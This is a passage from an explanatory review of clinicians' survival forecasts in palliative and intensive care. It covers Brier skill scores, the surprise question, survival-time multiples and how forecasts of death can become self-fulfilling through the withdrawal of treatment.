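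The paper does not include a calibration plot, which would show how closely the forecast probabilities matched actual survival. It reports that patients given lower chances of surviving 30 days died sooner, so the forecasts showed discrimination, meaning they separated higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The researchers caution that the close averages may reflect the "wisdom of crowds", in which different people's errors cancel out, and may be a poor guide to the accuracy of any one patient's forecast.

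### How much skill did the forecasts have?

*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* gives both Brier scores and an "index of predictive accuracy", which is supposed to be the same as the skill score. The published index values do not match that definition. They include 0.720 for doctors at 30 days, which would be an extraordinarily good skill score.

Of the patients, 39.7% died within 30 days and 60.3% survived. Forecasting the base rate for everyone would have scored 0.397 × 0.603 = 0.239. The doctors' skill was therefore

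1 − 0.169 / 0.239 = 0.29

Dividing by 0.603 instead gives the published figure, since 1 − 0.169 / 0.603 = 0.72. A forecaster who gave every patient a 100% chance of dying within 30 days would get a Brier score of 0.603, because each of the 60.3% who survived would add an error of 1. The other published values fit the same pattern, apart from small rounding differences. The index therefore compares the clinicians with a forecaster who predicts that every patient will die by the date in question.

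The table gives the skill recomputed against the base rate.

| Death within | Observed | Doctors' average forecast | Doctors' Brier score | Brier score of the base rate | Doctors' skill | Nurses' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 days | 5.9% | 9.4% | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 7 days | 13.7% | 16.8% | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
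| 15 days | 25.0% | 26.9% | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 30 days | 39.7% | 41.8% | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 60 days | 56.8% | 56.9% | 0.183 | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Doctors and nurses still forecast better than the base rate at every date, even though the comparison slightly favours the base rate, which nobody knew until the patients had died. Using the base rate as the baseline mainly changes how skill appears to vary with the length of the forecast. The published index for doctors falls from 0.984 at one day to 0.578 at 60 days, which the paper presents as a "horizon effect", meaning that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. Much of that fall occurs because the index's baseline is a forecast that every patient will die, which is far less accurate at one day than at 60. Against the base rate, doctors' skill is highest at seven days and declines fairly gently after that.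 The one-day figure rests on only about 46 deaths, and the confidence interval for its Brier score corresponds to a skill between about 0.18 and 0.47.

The Brier score also doesn't determine how well calibrated the doctors were. By Murphy's formula, their resolution at 30 days must exceed their calibration term by 0.239 − 0.169 = 0.070. The published figures therefore fit perfect calibration with a resolution of 0.070, but they also fit a calibration term of 0.02 with a resolution of 0.09. In the second case, correcting the doctors' percentages with arithmetic would have raised their skill from 0.29 to 0.38. The small gap between the average forecast and the death rate accounts for only 0.0004 of the calibration term.

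Chu and colleagues found only two earlier studies that gave Brier scores for clinicians' forecasts of survival, with averages of 0.22 and 0.24. They call this slightly better than chance, because forecasting 50% for everyone scores 0.25. If 30% of the patients in such a study died, giving every patient a 30% chance of death would score 0.21, which is better than both averages.

### Comparing percentages with lengths of time

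Studies that compare probabilities with estimates of survival time usually find one format more accurate, but the result depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. In the best-known comparison, Hui and colleagues (2011) asked eight doctors and 20 nurses to estimate survival in days for 151 patients with advanced cancer in an acute palliative care unit, and to give the probability of survival at seven time points, from 24 hours to six months. According to White and colleagues' review of survival predictions, a probability counted as correct if it was at least 70% and the patient survived, or at most 30% and the patient died. The probabilities were more accurate than the estimates in days at every time point.

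However, the two formats were scored very differently. An estimate in days counted as correct only if it fell within 33% of actual survival, which even Dr Davies would manage only 23% of the time. The test for probabilities can be extremely easy to pass. In PiPS2, where 97.5% of patients survived the first day, a clinician who wrote "90%" for everyone without examining them would have been correct for 97.5% of patients.

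The 30/70 rule also penalizes doctors who honestly report uncertainty. If a patient's true chance of surviving is 60%, a doctor who says 60% is counted as wrong whether the patient lives or dies, while one who says 70% is counted as right six times out of ten. The rule scores forecasts of 71% and 100% the same.

Palliative care doctors in Mumbai used the same rule for 160 patients with advanced cancers of the liver, gallbladder or pancreas, and their probabilities scored far worse. Only 24% of the 30-day probabilities counted as correct, mostly because the doctors were often unsure. They gave 65% of their answers between 40% and 60%, which automatically counted as wrong. Median survival was 24 days, so many patients had roughly even chances of surviving for 30 days. About 70% of the remaining answers were correct.

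The rule creates another misleading pattern near death. Chu and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians repeatedly forecast whether patients in a palliative care unit would survive the next 24 and 48 hours. The accuracy of the probabilities worsened over the last 14 days of life, while the accuracy of the survival time estimates stayed constant. But a clinician who gives most patients a high chance of surviving the next 24 hours will be right about patients 14 days from death, who all survive that long, and wrong about patients on their last day. This pattern would appear even if the clinician's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, because the researchers sorted the forecasts by how long each patient had left to live, which nobody knew at the time of the forecast.

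Discrimination is a fairer basis for comparison, since both estimated survival times and probabilities can be used to rank patients. White and colleagues found three studies that asked for the probability of surviving six months, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.78. In another study, listed by Chu and colleagues, oncologists chose one of seven probabilities of surviving two years for each of 263 American outpatients, and the AUROC was 0.81. These values are no higher than the 0.82 and 0.86 for estimated survival times in the East Asian palliative care units described earlier. The patients and time spans differ too much to show which format is better, but these results don't suggest that clinicians rank patients better when they use probabilities.

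The same American study shows that even a more lenient scoring rule can mislead. It counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 0.49 of the outcome (1 for alive, 0 for dead), so a forecast of 50% was again always wrong. By this rule, 62% of the forecasts were accurate, 26% were pessimistic and 12% were optimistic. But the oncologists may not have been pessimistic. If they gave many patients a 25% chance of surviving and exactly a quarter of those patients survived, the rule would count the forecast for every survivor as pessimistic.

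### The surprise question

The surprise question asks clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died, without asking for a probability. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, explain that it is meant to counter clinicians' optimism by asking whether death is possible rather than likely. A clinician who answers "no, I would not be surprised" marks the patient as at risk.

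Several reviews have pooled results for the surprise question. *The utility of the surprise question* (van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues, 2022) cites two from 2017. Downar and colleagues found a sensitivity of 67.0% and a specificity of 80.2%, and Nicola White and colleagues found that 74.8% of answers were correct. Van Lummel and colleagues pooled 59 studies with 88,268 answers and found a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 74.0%. Gupta and colleagues later pooled 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all, and found that both were 69%.

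These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 3.4 for Downar, 2.7 for van Lummel and 2.2 for Gupta. A "not surprised" answer therefore raises the odds of death two- or threefold, but the patient's resulting risk also depends on the base rate. Van Lummel and colleagues estimate that if 5% of a clinician's patients die within the year, 12.6% of those with a "not surprised" answer will die, rising to 47.8% if 25% of all the patients die. A "surprised" answer is more dependable, with 98.0% of those patients surviving at the 5% base rate and 88.6% at the 25% rate.

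Gupta and colleagues conclude that the surprise question works best in groups with high death rates. Where more than 23% of patients died, clinicians answered "not surprised" for 83% of those who died, compared with 62% where fewer than 14% died. But they also gave that answer for more of the survivors (44% compared with 26%). "Not surprised" was therefore weaker evidence that a patient would die in the high-risk groups, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 compared with 2.4, although "surprised" was stronger evidence of survival. Much of the apparent improvement probably comes from clinicians answering "not surprised" more readily when many of their patients are dying.

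The surprise question has a pooled sensitivity of about 70%, but individual studies vary widely. Japanese palliative care doctors said they would not be surprised if 1,851 of their 2,361 patients died within 30 days. These included 96% of the patients who died in that time, but also 63% of those who survived. In a Taiwanese hospital study of 21,098 patients, nurses gave this answer for 46% of the patients who died within a year and 9% of the survivors.

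One reason is that clinicians disagree about how likely a death must be before it stops being surprising. White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) gave family doctors in six European countries 20 descriptions of invented patients (*An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*). For each patient, the doctors answered the surprise question and estimated the probability of death within a year. The researchers ranked each doctor's answers by probability and looked for the point above which the doctor was never surprised.

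Among the 250 doctors who completed enough cases, this threshold averaged 49.8%. It was 30% or lower for a quarter of them and 65% or higher for another quarter. The average was 41% in the Netherlands and 57% in Italy. Only 45% of the doctors were fully consistent. The rest were sometimes surprised by one death but not by another that they had rated less likely.

An average threshold near 50% means that many of these doctors took the question to ask whether death was likely, although it is meant to ask whether death is possible. Practice with real patients may differ. In the groups where fewer than 14% of patients died, Gupta and colleagues found that only 22% of those marked as at risk died. Clinicians there may have used a threshold of about 50% and greatly overestimated the risk, or they may have estimated the risk accurately and used a much lower threshold. A percentage could distinguish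 between these explanations, but a yes-or-no answer cannot.

Researchers can still turn the answers into probabilities by recording what happens to the patients. *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality* covers 867 Dutch patients with advanced cancer, of whom 41.6% died within a year. Of the patients whose death would have surprised the clinician, 18% died, compared with 63% of the others. Replacing each answer with the matching percentage would give a skill score of about 0.21, which is somewhat inflated because the percentages come from the same patients. The same percentages would be badly wrong in a family practice where 5% of patients die each year.

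### A median and its multiples

Most probabilistic questions ask for the chance that a patient will survive until a fixed date. In the Sydney oncology study, Stockler and colleagues instead asked how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The three answers describe a worst case, a typical case and a best case, respectively.

The worst-case estimates were as well calibrated as the medians, with 10% of patients dying before the worst-case date. But 17% outlived the best-case date, when only 10% should have, and some patients were still alive when the study ended. The oncologists had underestimated how long the longest-surviving patients would live.

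Stockler and colleagues therefore proposed asking doctors only for the median and calculating the rest from it. The typical range is half to double the median, the worst case is a sixth of it, and the best case is three to four times it. The doctor starts from the median survival of similar patients, adjusts it for this patient, and then adjusts the calculated limits for anything else unusual.

The exponential curve behind these multiples also converts an estimated median survival into a probability of surviving to any date. A median of six months implies a 71% chance of surviving three months and a 25% chance of surviving a year. If the curve has roughly the right shape, a doctor who can estimate a median doesn't also need to be good at estimating probabilities.

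Kiely, Martin and colleagues (2013) asked 21 oncologists to estimate the "median survival of a group of identical patients" for each of 114 people with advanced cancer. This wording avoids confusion between the median and the mean. The researchers also set criteria for success in advance, including that half the patients should outlive their estimate and that half should live for between half and double it.

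Later work also changed the worst case from a sixth of the median to a quarter. In a trial of a drug for advanced stomach cancer, oncologists in four countries estimated survival for 152 patients. Chu and colleagues report that 29% of the estimates were within 33% of actual survival, so the single figures were about as inaccurate as those in Sydney. The scenarios were much more accurate. Nine percent of patients died within a quarter of the estimated time, 57% lived for between half and double the estimate, and 12% lived for at least three times the estimate. An exponential curve would give 16%, 46% and 12.5%. The trial admitted only patients who were still fairly active, which may explain why fewer died early.

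These results are evidence of calibration but provide little evidence of discrimination. An oncologist who gave every patient the correct median for the whole trial could produce equally accurate scenarios, just as Dr Brook was well calibrated with a flat 40%. In the stomach cancer trial, the C statistic for the estimates was only 0.62, so the oncologists were not much better than chance at telling which of two patients would live longer. A family told "between six months and two years" may be getting an accurate range for patients in general, but only a little information about their relative.

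The multiples fail when the survival curve has a different shape. Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma*, tested them on published survival curves from 15 drug trials, using the actual median in place of an oncologist's estimate. For targeted drugs, which block a specific fault in the cancer cells, a quarter of the median gave an acceptable worst case in four of five treatment groups. For immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer, that multiple failed in all ten testable groups.

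Immunotherapy works for years in some patients and hardly at all in others, so many deaths come early and the survival curve then flattens. In the one group on combined immunotherapy that had reached its median survival, the median was 73 months. A doctor who used the multiples would have taken a quarter of that and told patients that the worst case was about 18 months. That is nearly five times as long as the average of 3.9 months by which the first 10% of patients had died across the five groups on combined immunotherapy.

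A sixth of the median did better, but still worked in only 60% of the immunotherapy groups. Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest that doctors instead give these patients the percentage alive at one, two and five years. For patients starting treatment with a single immunotherapy drug, those figures were 73%, 58% and 43%.

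## How well do intensive care clinicians predict death?

Intensive care units use ventilators, dialysis and drugs that maintain blood pressure to treat patients whose lungs, circulation or other organs are failing. Most of these patients survive. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* puts worldwide intensive care mortality at about 16%. Families usually ask intensive care doctors whether a patient will die, rather than when, which is the usual question in hospice care.

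Intensive care clinicians often learn within days whether a prediction of death was right. In one unit at the University of Chicago, about half of the patients who died did so by the third day, and more than three quarters of the survivors had left the unit by then, according to *It's official -- Someone's being too negative*, an article on the critical care website PulmCCM.

Treatment can also change the outcome, so a forecast has to assume some level of care. Escher, Ricou and colleagues (2018), in *ICU physicians’ and internists’ survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission*, asked doctors in Geneva for two forecasts about each of 201 hospital patients, one assuming intensive care and one assuming an ordinary ward. Intensive care doctors gave 59% of the patients a better than 60% chance of surviving with intensive care, but gave only 25% a chance that high on the ward. Each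 patient received only one kind of care, so nobody could check the other forecast. Yet the difference between the two forecasts is what matters for admission, especially, as Cox and colleagues (2021) point out, where resources are limited.

The percentage of correct forecasts can be misleading because most patients survive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, asked staff in a Shanghai unit whether each of 312 patients would be alive after 28 days. Doctors were right 90.1% of the time and nurses 64.4%. In a unit with the worldwide intensive care mortality of 16%, predicting survival for every patient would be right 84% of the time.

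### Yes or no, and how sure?

In 2013 and 2014, researchers in five intensive care units in Philadelphia enrolled 303 patients who had been there for three to six days. All had needed a ventilator for more than 48 hours, drugs to support their circulation for more than 24 hours, or both. The researchers left out patients with shorter stays, partly because their outcomes are often easy to foresee.

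The patient's senior physician and bedside nurse each made six yes-or-no predictions: whether the patient would leave hospital alive, and whether, at six months, the patient would be alive, be back home, use the toilet independently, climb ten stairs and think clearly. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. The study included 47 physicians and 128 nurses, and the researchers learned the six-month outcome for 299 patients, of whom 130 had died.

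For death within six months, the physicians' C statistic was 0.76 and the nurses' was 0.69. Because 43% of patients died, the odds of death before any forecast were 43 to 57, or 0.75. A physician's forecast of death had a likelihood ratio of 5.91, which raises the odds to about 4.5, a risk of about 82%. A forecast of survival had a likelihood ratio of 0.41, which lowers the risk to about 24%.

Physicians were confident in 120 of these forecasts (a rating of 4 or 5). For those patients, the C statistic was 0.90 and the positive likelihood ratio was 33. The published ratios imply that physicians confidently forecast 35 deaths and that 33 of those patients died. The likelihood ratio is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 8 to 131) because it depends on just two unexpected survivors.

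Subtracting the confident forecasts from the total gives approximate figures for the rest:

| Physician's forecast for six months | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Will die, confident | 35 | 94% |
| Will die, not confident | about 64 | about 75% |
| Will survive, not confident | about 112 | about 36% |
| Will survive, confident | 85 | 8% |

The confidence ratings therefore contained a good deal of information. Treating the four rows as a single risk scale gives an AUROC of about 0.83. The yes-or-no answers alone give 0.76 because they leave so many pairs of patients tied. These ties also mean that the 0.76 is not directly comparable with AUROCs from studies that asked for percentages.

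Physicians were confident about the easier cases, and roughly half of the patients they were unsure about died. Being more confident would therefore not bring them to 0.90 for all their patients.

The physician and nurse confidently made the same forecast for 66 patients. They expected 15 of these to die, and 14 did (likelihood ratio 40, confidence interval 6 to 284). Confident physicians alone were right about a similar proportion, 33 out of 35, so the nurse's agreement seems to have added little to a confident forecast of death. It may have helped more with other outcomes. When physicians were confident that a patient would not be back home in six months, the likelihood ratio was 5.6, and it was 15.2 when a confident nurse agreed.

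Forecasts of cognition were much weaker. Among the survivors, 38% had trouble remembering, thinking clearly or solving everyday problems. The risk was only about 59% when the physician had forecast such trouble, and still about 31% when the physician had forecast normal thinking. The C statistic was 0.61 for physicians and 0.55 for nurses, which was not clearly better than guessing. Physicians did only slightly better when they were confident (0.62) than when they were not (0.58). Cognition is also harder to score than death, and the researchers relied on telephone interviews with patients or relatives, who may have had different ideas of clear thinking.

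The study did not measure calibration, because no clinician stated a probability. Of the patients whom physicians confidently expected to die, 94% did, but a "very confident" physician might have meant an 80% or a 99.9% chance of death. The researchers warn that clinicians could separate high-risk from low-risk patients and still grossly misjudge the risk.

### Do too few forecasts of death mean optimism?

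The Philadelphia physicians forecast about 99 deaths within six months, but 128 patients died. They forecast about 49 deaths in hospital, but 69 patients died there, a proportionally larger shortfall. Only 29 of those 69 were among the patients they had expected to die in hospital. These underestimates look like the optimism found in the hospice studies.

As in PiPS2, though, well-calibrated physicians could produce the same counts by answering "survive" whenever survival is more likely. The third row of the table covers about 112 patients with an average risk of about 36%, and about 40 of them died. Each of those deaths counts as one the physician failed to predict, though the physician may have judged the risk correctly.

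A Brazilian study of urgent referrals to intensive care provides better evidence of optimism, because it found a group of patients whom doctors expected to live but who mostly died. Doctors predicted the outcomes of 2,103 acutely ill patients at referral. Of about 1,725 patients whom they expected to survive without severe disability, 34% died in hospital. Of about 324 whom they expected to survive with severe disability, 66% died. They expected only 54 to die, and 51 of those did.

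Doctors forecast 54 deaths, but 859 patients died. This gap makes the doctors look more optimistic than they were, because most of it came from the first group, for whom survival was the likelier outcome. Doctors also forecast survival for the second group, but most of those patients died. That suggests doctors were too optimistic about very sick patients, although some may have chosen the middle option to mean that the outlook was bad.

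Even though the researchers counted "survival with severe disability" as a forecast of death, the forecasts identified only 31% of the patients who died. The AUROC was 0.61, much lower than in most studies of patients already in intensive care. Doctors were more often wrong about sicker patients and about those who went on to receive intensive care.

### Forecasts repeated every day

For *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death* (2011), Meadow, Pohlman and colleagues asked staff at the Chicago unit every day whether patients would die in hospital or go home. They questioned the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge), a fellow, a resident and a nurse about each of 560 patients, and collected more than 6,000 answers.

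Of the 206 patients for whom anybody forecast death on any day, 107 died in hospital and 99 survived. The forecasts were more reliable when colleagues agreed. The likelihood ratios in this table follow from the published counts, with 127 deaths and 433 survivors in all:

| Forecasts of death during the stay | Patients | Died in hospital | Share of all deaths | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
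| At least one | 206 | 52% | 84% | 3.7 |
| More than one person on the same day | 145 | 66% | 76% | 6.7 |
| Unanimous on at least one day | 94 | 84% | 62% | 18 |

Stricter rules gave fewer false alarms but missed more deaths, so all three rules had an AUROC of roughly 0.8. Once everybody agreed that a patient would die, repeating the forecast on later days improved accuracy only a little. PulmCCM reports that 16% of patients survived after at least one day of unanimous forecasts of death, compared with 12% after three or more such days. Nobody had forecast death for 20 of the 127 patients who died.

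About half of the 206 patients "predicted to die" survived, but a patient entered this group if any of four people forecast death on any day. The group therefore included everybody's false alarms, and a longer stay gave more chances for one, so the result doesn't mean that a single doctor's forecasts of death were wrong half the time. It also doesn't show that the forecasters were too pessimistic. Someone who judges risk accurately and forecasts death whenever it is above 50% will still be wrong about nearly half of the patients whose risk is 55%.

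Staff often disagreed about whether a patient would survive. Among patients who stayed at least four days, 75% had at least one forecast of death and one of survival. In a reply published by PulmCCM, Meadow writes that when staff disagreed, attending physicians were more likely to expect survival and nurses to expect death. About half of these patients lived, so neither group was clearly more accurate.

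A follow-up study examined what happened to patients who left hospital alive despite forecasts that they would die there. It covered 350 patients who had spent at least 72 hours in the unit, again with more than 6,000 daily forecasts. At least one person forecast death in hospital for 187 patients, and 104 of them (56%) did die there. But of the 120 patients for whom more than one person forecast death, 112 (93%) died within six months. Only about 4% were alive and fairly independent, with a score above 70 on the Barthel index, a 100-point scale of everyday abilities such as washing and walking.

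The 56% and 93% figures are not directly comparable, because the 93% covers only forecasts on which staff agreed. But in the earlier study, forecasts on which staff agreed were right about death in hospital only 66% of the time. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the longer period.

Physicians in Philadelphia, answering alone, showed the same pattern. About 59% of the patients they expected to die in hospital did so, compared with about 82% of those they expected to die within six months. Part of the difference arises because 23% of all patients died in hospital and 43% within six months, and any forecast of death is right more often when more patients die. The likelihood ratio was also slightly higher for the six-month forecasts, at 5.9 compared with 4.8. Physicians could often recognise a patient who would not recover, but they were less able to tell whether the patient would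 die before discharge.

The absence of a forecast of death was weak evidence that a patient would do well. Of the 163 patients in the follow-up for whom nobody had forecast death, 41% were alive and fairly independent after six months, while the rest had died or needed more help.

### When doctors give percentages

Several research groups have asked intensive care staff to estimate patients' probability of death, and nearly all found good discrimination. McClish and Powell (1989), in *How Well Can Physicians Estimate Mortality in a Medical Intensive Care Unit?*, report an AUROC of 0.89 for physicians' estimates in 523 patients, against 0.83 for a model based on a standard severity score. Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians*, found 0.90 for doctors and 0.85 for nurses among 162 surgical patients in Ghent, although only about one in eight died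 in the unit.

Calibration was often worse, and clinicians usually erred by being too pessimistic. Wildman, Sanderson and colleagues, in *Implications of prognostic pessimism in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, studied 832 people admitted to 92 intensive care units and three high dependency units in the United Kingdom. The patients were at least 45 years old and had a severe flare-up of COPD, a disease that obstructs the airways, or of asthma. On admission, doctors estimated each patient's chance of being alive after 180 days. The average estimate was 49%, but 62% survived.

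The gap between predicted and actual survival was widest for patients with the lowest forecasts. Doctors gave the lowest fifth about a 10% chance of survival, and 40% survived. They gave the lowest tenth about 3%, and 36% survived. The doctors were right that these patients had worse prospects than the others, but a forecast of 62%, the average survival rate, for everyone in that tenth would have been more accurate by the Brier score.

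The doctors' average estimate was 13 percentage points too low, which overstated certainty alone would not explain. If their estimates were merely too extreme, they would be too low for the sickest patients and too high for the healthiest, and these errors would tend to cancel in the average.

In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) found a similar error in a more varied group. They enrolled 961 patients in Austria, France and Switzerland, nearly all within 36 hours of going on a ventilator. A nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician each marked the patient's chance of surviving 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty-six percent of the patients died.

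The AUROC was 0.74 for nurses, 0.78 for junior doctors and 0.75 for attending physicians. When staff estimated a 0% to 60% chance of survival, observed survival was about 20 percentage points higher, so roughly one in five patients given almost no chance survived. Estimates were fairly accurate for patients with good prospects. The pattern held for doctors and nurses, for medical and surgical patients, and across centres and age groups.

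An error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to a forecast's expected Brier score, which is substantial when forecasting the base rate for every patient would score about 0.19.

Doctors in the Geneva study gave bands of probability instead of exact figures, and the results allow a comparison between two kinds of doctor. The table shows how many patients survived 28 days. It uses the forecasts that assumed intensive care for patients who went there, and the forecasts that assumed the ward for the others.

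| Forecast chance of survival | Intensive care doctors, patients admitted | Internists, patients admitted | Internists, patients kept on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 12 |
| 10–40% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| 41–60% | 18 of 27 (67%) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| 61–90% | 30 of 42 (71%) | 40 of 53 (75%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Over 90% | 32 of 35 (91%) | 39 of 41 (95%) | 3 of 3 |

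The intensive care doctors were too pessimistic about patients they gave a 10–40% chance. The internists, who cared for patients on the general wards, were fairly accurate for those who went to intensive care. They also discriminated better among these patients, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.63.

The same internists were far too pessimistic about survival with care on their own wards. Even if every patient's chance of survival had been at the top of the range the internist chose, only about 33 of the 61 patients who stayed on the ward would have been expected to survive, but 43 did. The comparison between the two doctors is tentative because the groups are small and the doctors had usually discussed the patient before answering.

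*Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit* also describes a consistent tendency among doctors and nurses to underestimate survival. Wildman and colleagues cite an American study, part of the large SUPPORT project, in which doctors were more pessimistic than a prognostic model about patients with obstructive lung disease. Most of this research leaves out patients whom intensive care units turn away, but Escher and colleagues describe a French study that included them. Doctors in that study overestimated mortality both for the patients they admitted and for those they did not.

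*Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* (2013) provides less direct evidence of poor calibration. It followed doctors' forecasts from the second to the seventh day in intensive care. The doctors ranked patients better than statistical models did, with AUROCs of 0.78–0.79 against 0.71–0.74, but their Brier scores were about the same (0.15–0.18 against 0.16–0.18). Better ranking should normally produce a better Brier score, so poor calibration probably offset the doctors' advantage. The scores don't show whether the doctors overestimated or underestimated the risk of death.

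Two studies found no clear miscalibration. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022) asked doctors in São Paulo to estimate how likely each of 118 patients was to survive or die in hospital. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.82 for residents, fellows and senior physicians, and their estimates did not depart significantly from perfect calibration. But the study included only 45 deaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate error. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* also describes four groups of doctors as reasonably well calibrated, and attributes the differences in their overall performance mainly to discrimination.

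Intensive care doctors often, but not always, overestimate the risk of death. They overestimate it most when they see little hope, and those forecasts are also the most likely to affect treatment. *Accuracy of predictions of survival at admission to the intensive care unit* (2001), a study from a cancer centre, concludes that forecasts made within days of admission are statistically valid but not reliable enough to justify irrevocable decisions.

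Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, collected daily estimates of survival for 851 patients on ventilators in 15 hospitals. For 341 of them, a doctor estimated at least once that the chance of leaving the unit alive was below 10%. Only 304 of the 851 patients died in the unit, so at least 37 of the 341 (11%) left it alive, slightly more than the forecast chance of under 10%. The number of survivors among the 341 was higher if any of the other patients died in the unit.

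Doctors also withdrew life support more often after giving a patient less than a 10% chance of survival. If some of those patients would otherwise have lived, the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Boeck and colleagues conclude that any such withdrawals in their own study would have made the staff look less pessimistic than they were.

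## Do predictions of death help to cause it?

A forecast of death can come true because people act on it. For example, a doctor who expects a patient to die may tell the family, and together they may decide to stop the ventilator or not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. When the patient dies, the forecast counts as correct, even if the patient would have lived with full treatment. In that case the forecast was wrong when the doctor made it, and it is called a self-fulfilling prediction. If the patient would have died anyway, the forecast was right and the decision changed only the date of death.

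When a patient dies after clinicians predict death and withdraw treatment, the records don't show whether the patient would have died anyway. Clinicians can discover that a forecast of death was wrong only if treatment continues, whereas they discover a mistaken forecast of survival when the patient dies.

Suppose Dr Evans has 200 patients in intensive care. He gives 100 of them a 10% risk of death, which is correct. He gives the other 100 a 90% risk, but with full treatment only 60 of them would die. He then withdraws life support from 75 of these 100, chosen at random, and all 75 die. So do 15 of the remaining 25, which makes 90 deaths, as he forecast. Thirty of the 90 would have lived with full treatment. The table shows scores for both him and a colleague who gives the two groups their true risks under full treatment, 10% and 60%.

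| | Full treatment for all | Support withdrawn from 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients given 90% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Evans's AUROC | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Evans's Brier score | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Colleague's Brier score | 0.165 | 0.135 |

Withdrawal makes Evans look perfectly calibrated and improves his discrimination. It also makes him look better than the colleague who knew the true risks.

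### Do doctors act on their forecasts?

A 2003 analysis of why doctors withdraw ventilation used the same 851 ventilated patients as the study by Rocker and colleagues. Of these patients, 539 came off the ventilator successfully, 146 died on it, and doctors withdrew it from 166. At any given time, withdrawal was 3.5 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 8.8) if the doctor put the chance of surviving intensive care below 10%, and 2.5 times as likely if the doctor expected severe cognitive impairment. These forecasts were more strongly associated with withdrawal than age or severity of illness were.

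Doctors therefore seem to act on their forecasts, but this doesn't make the forecasts wrong, since a doctor may notice signs of dying that severity scores miss. Withdrawal was 4.2 times as likely when the doctor believed that the patient did not want life support, which was the strongest association. Many withdrawals may simply respect the patient's wishes. However, *Prolonging life and delaying death*, a commentary on intensive care decisions, warns that doctors often assume what patients want instead of asking. Wishes can also depend on the forecast. Somebody who would accept a month on a ventilator for an even chance of survival might refuse it for a chance of one in twenty.

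The physicians in Philadelphia were also in charge of treatment, so the same uncertainty applies to their confident forecasts of death, which came true 94% of the time.

### Early limits on care after a brain haemorrhage

Bleeding inside the brain kills about 40% of patients within 30 days, and doctors differ greatly in how hard they try to save these patients. Becker (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, examined 87 cases. Thirty patients died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. Once withdrawal was added to a statistical model of who died, no other variable helped predict death, including the size of the bleed and the depth of coma.

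That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Withdrawing support from a patient with a severe brain injury nearly always leads to death, so withdrawal would predict death extremely well even if doctors chose only patients who were certain to die. The survival of nine of the 27 patients with both a deep coma and a very large haemorrhage is stronger evidence.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing hospitals. A doctor may write a do-not-resuscitate order because a particular patient is dying, but that one order hardly changes how often the hospital writes them overall. *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect* (Hemphill, 2007) describes a study of 8,233 patients with brain haemorrhage in 234 California hospitals. Patients had higher odds of dying in hospitals that wrote these orders more often in the first 24 hours, even after adjustment for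 patient and hospital differences. The hospitals with the highest rates of these orders also put fewer patients on ventilators and performed less brain surgery.

Hemphill reads a hospital's rate of orders as a sign of how aggressively it treats all such patients, including those without an order. He does not think the orders themselves killed anyone. But the adjustment was crude. It used ventilation as a stand-in for coma and did not include the size of the haemorrhage, so some high-rate hospitals may have had sicker patients.

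*Early care limitations independently predict mortality after intracerebral hemorrhage* has better measures of severity but fewer patients. Doctors limited care early for 34% of 270 patients. After adjustment for age, coma, and the size and location of the haemorrhage, these patients died within 30 days at about twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 2.17, confidence interval 1.38 to 3.41).

Another approach is to follow patients who receive full treatment. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* covers 109 patients at five hospitals who had no new do-not-resuscitate order in the first five days. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, 20.2% died within 30 days. The ICH Score, a widely used prognostic score, had predicted about 50%. Patients with higher scores still died more often, so the score was useful for ranking patients, but it greatly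 overstated their risk. One would expect such an overestimate if the score was developed using patients whose doctors had often limited treatment. But the study left out 148 patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before day five, and they probably had a worse outlook than others with the same score.

Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival improved markedly at their centre after it introduced a standard package of early care for brain haemorrhage. They attribute the improvement to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours.

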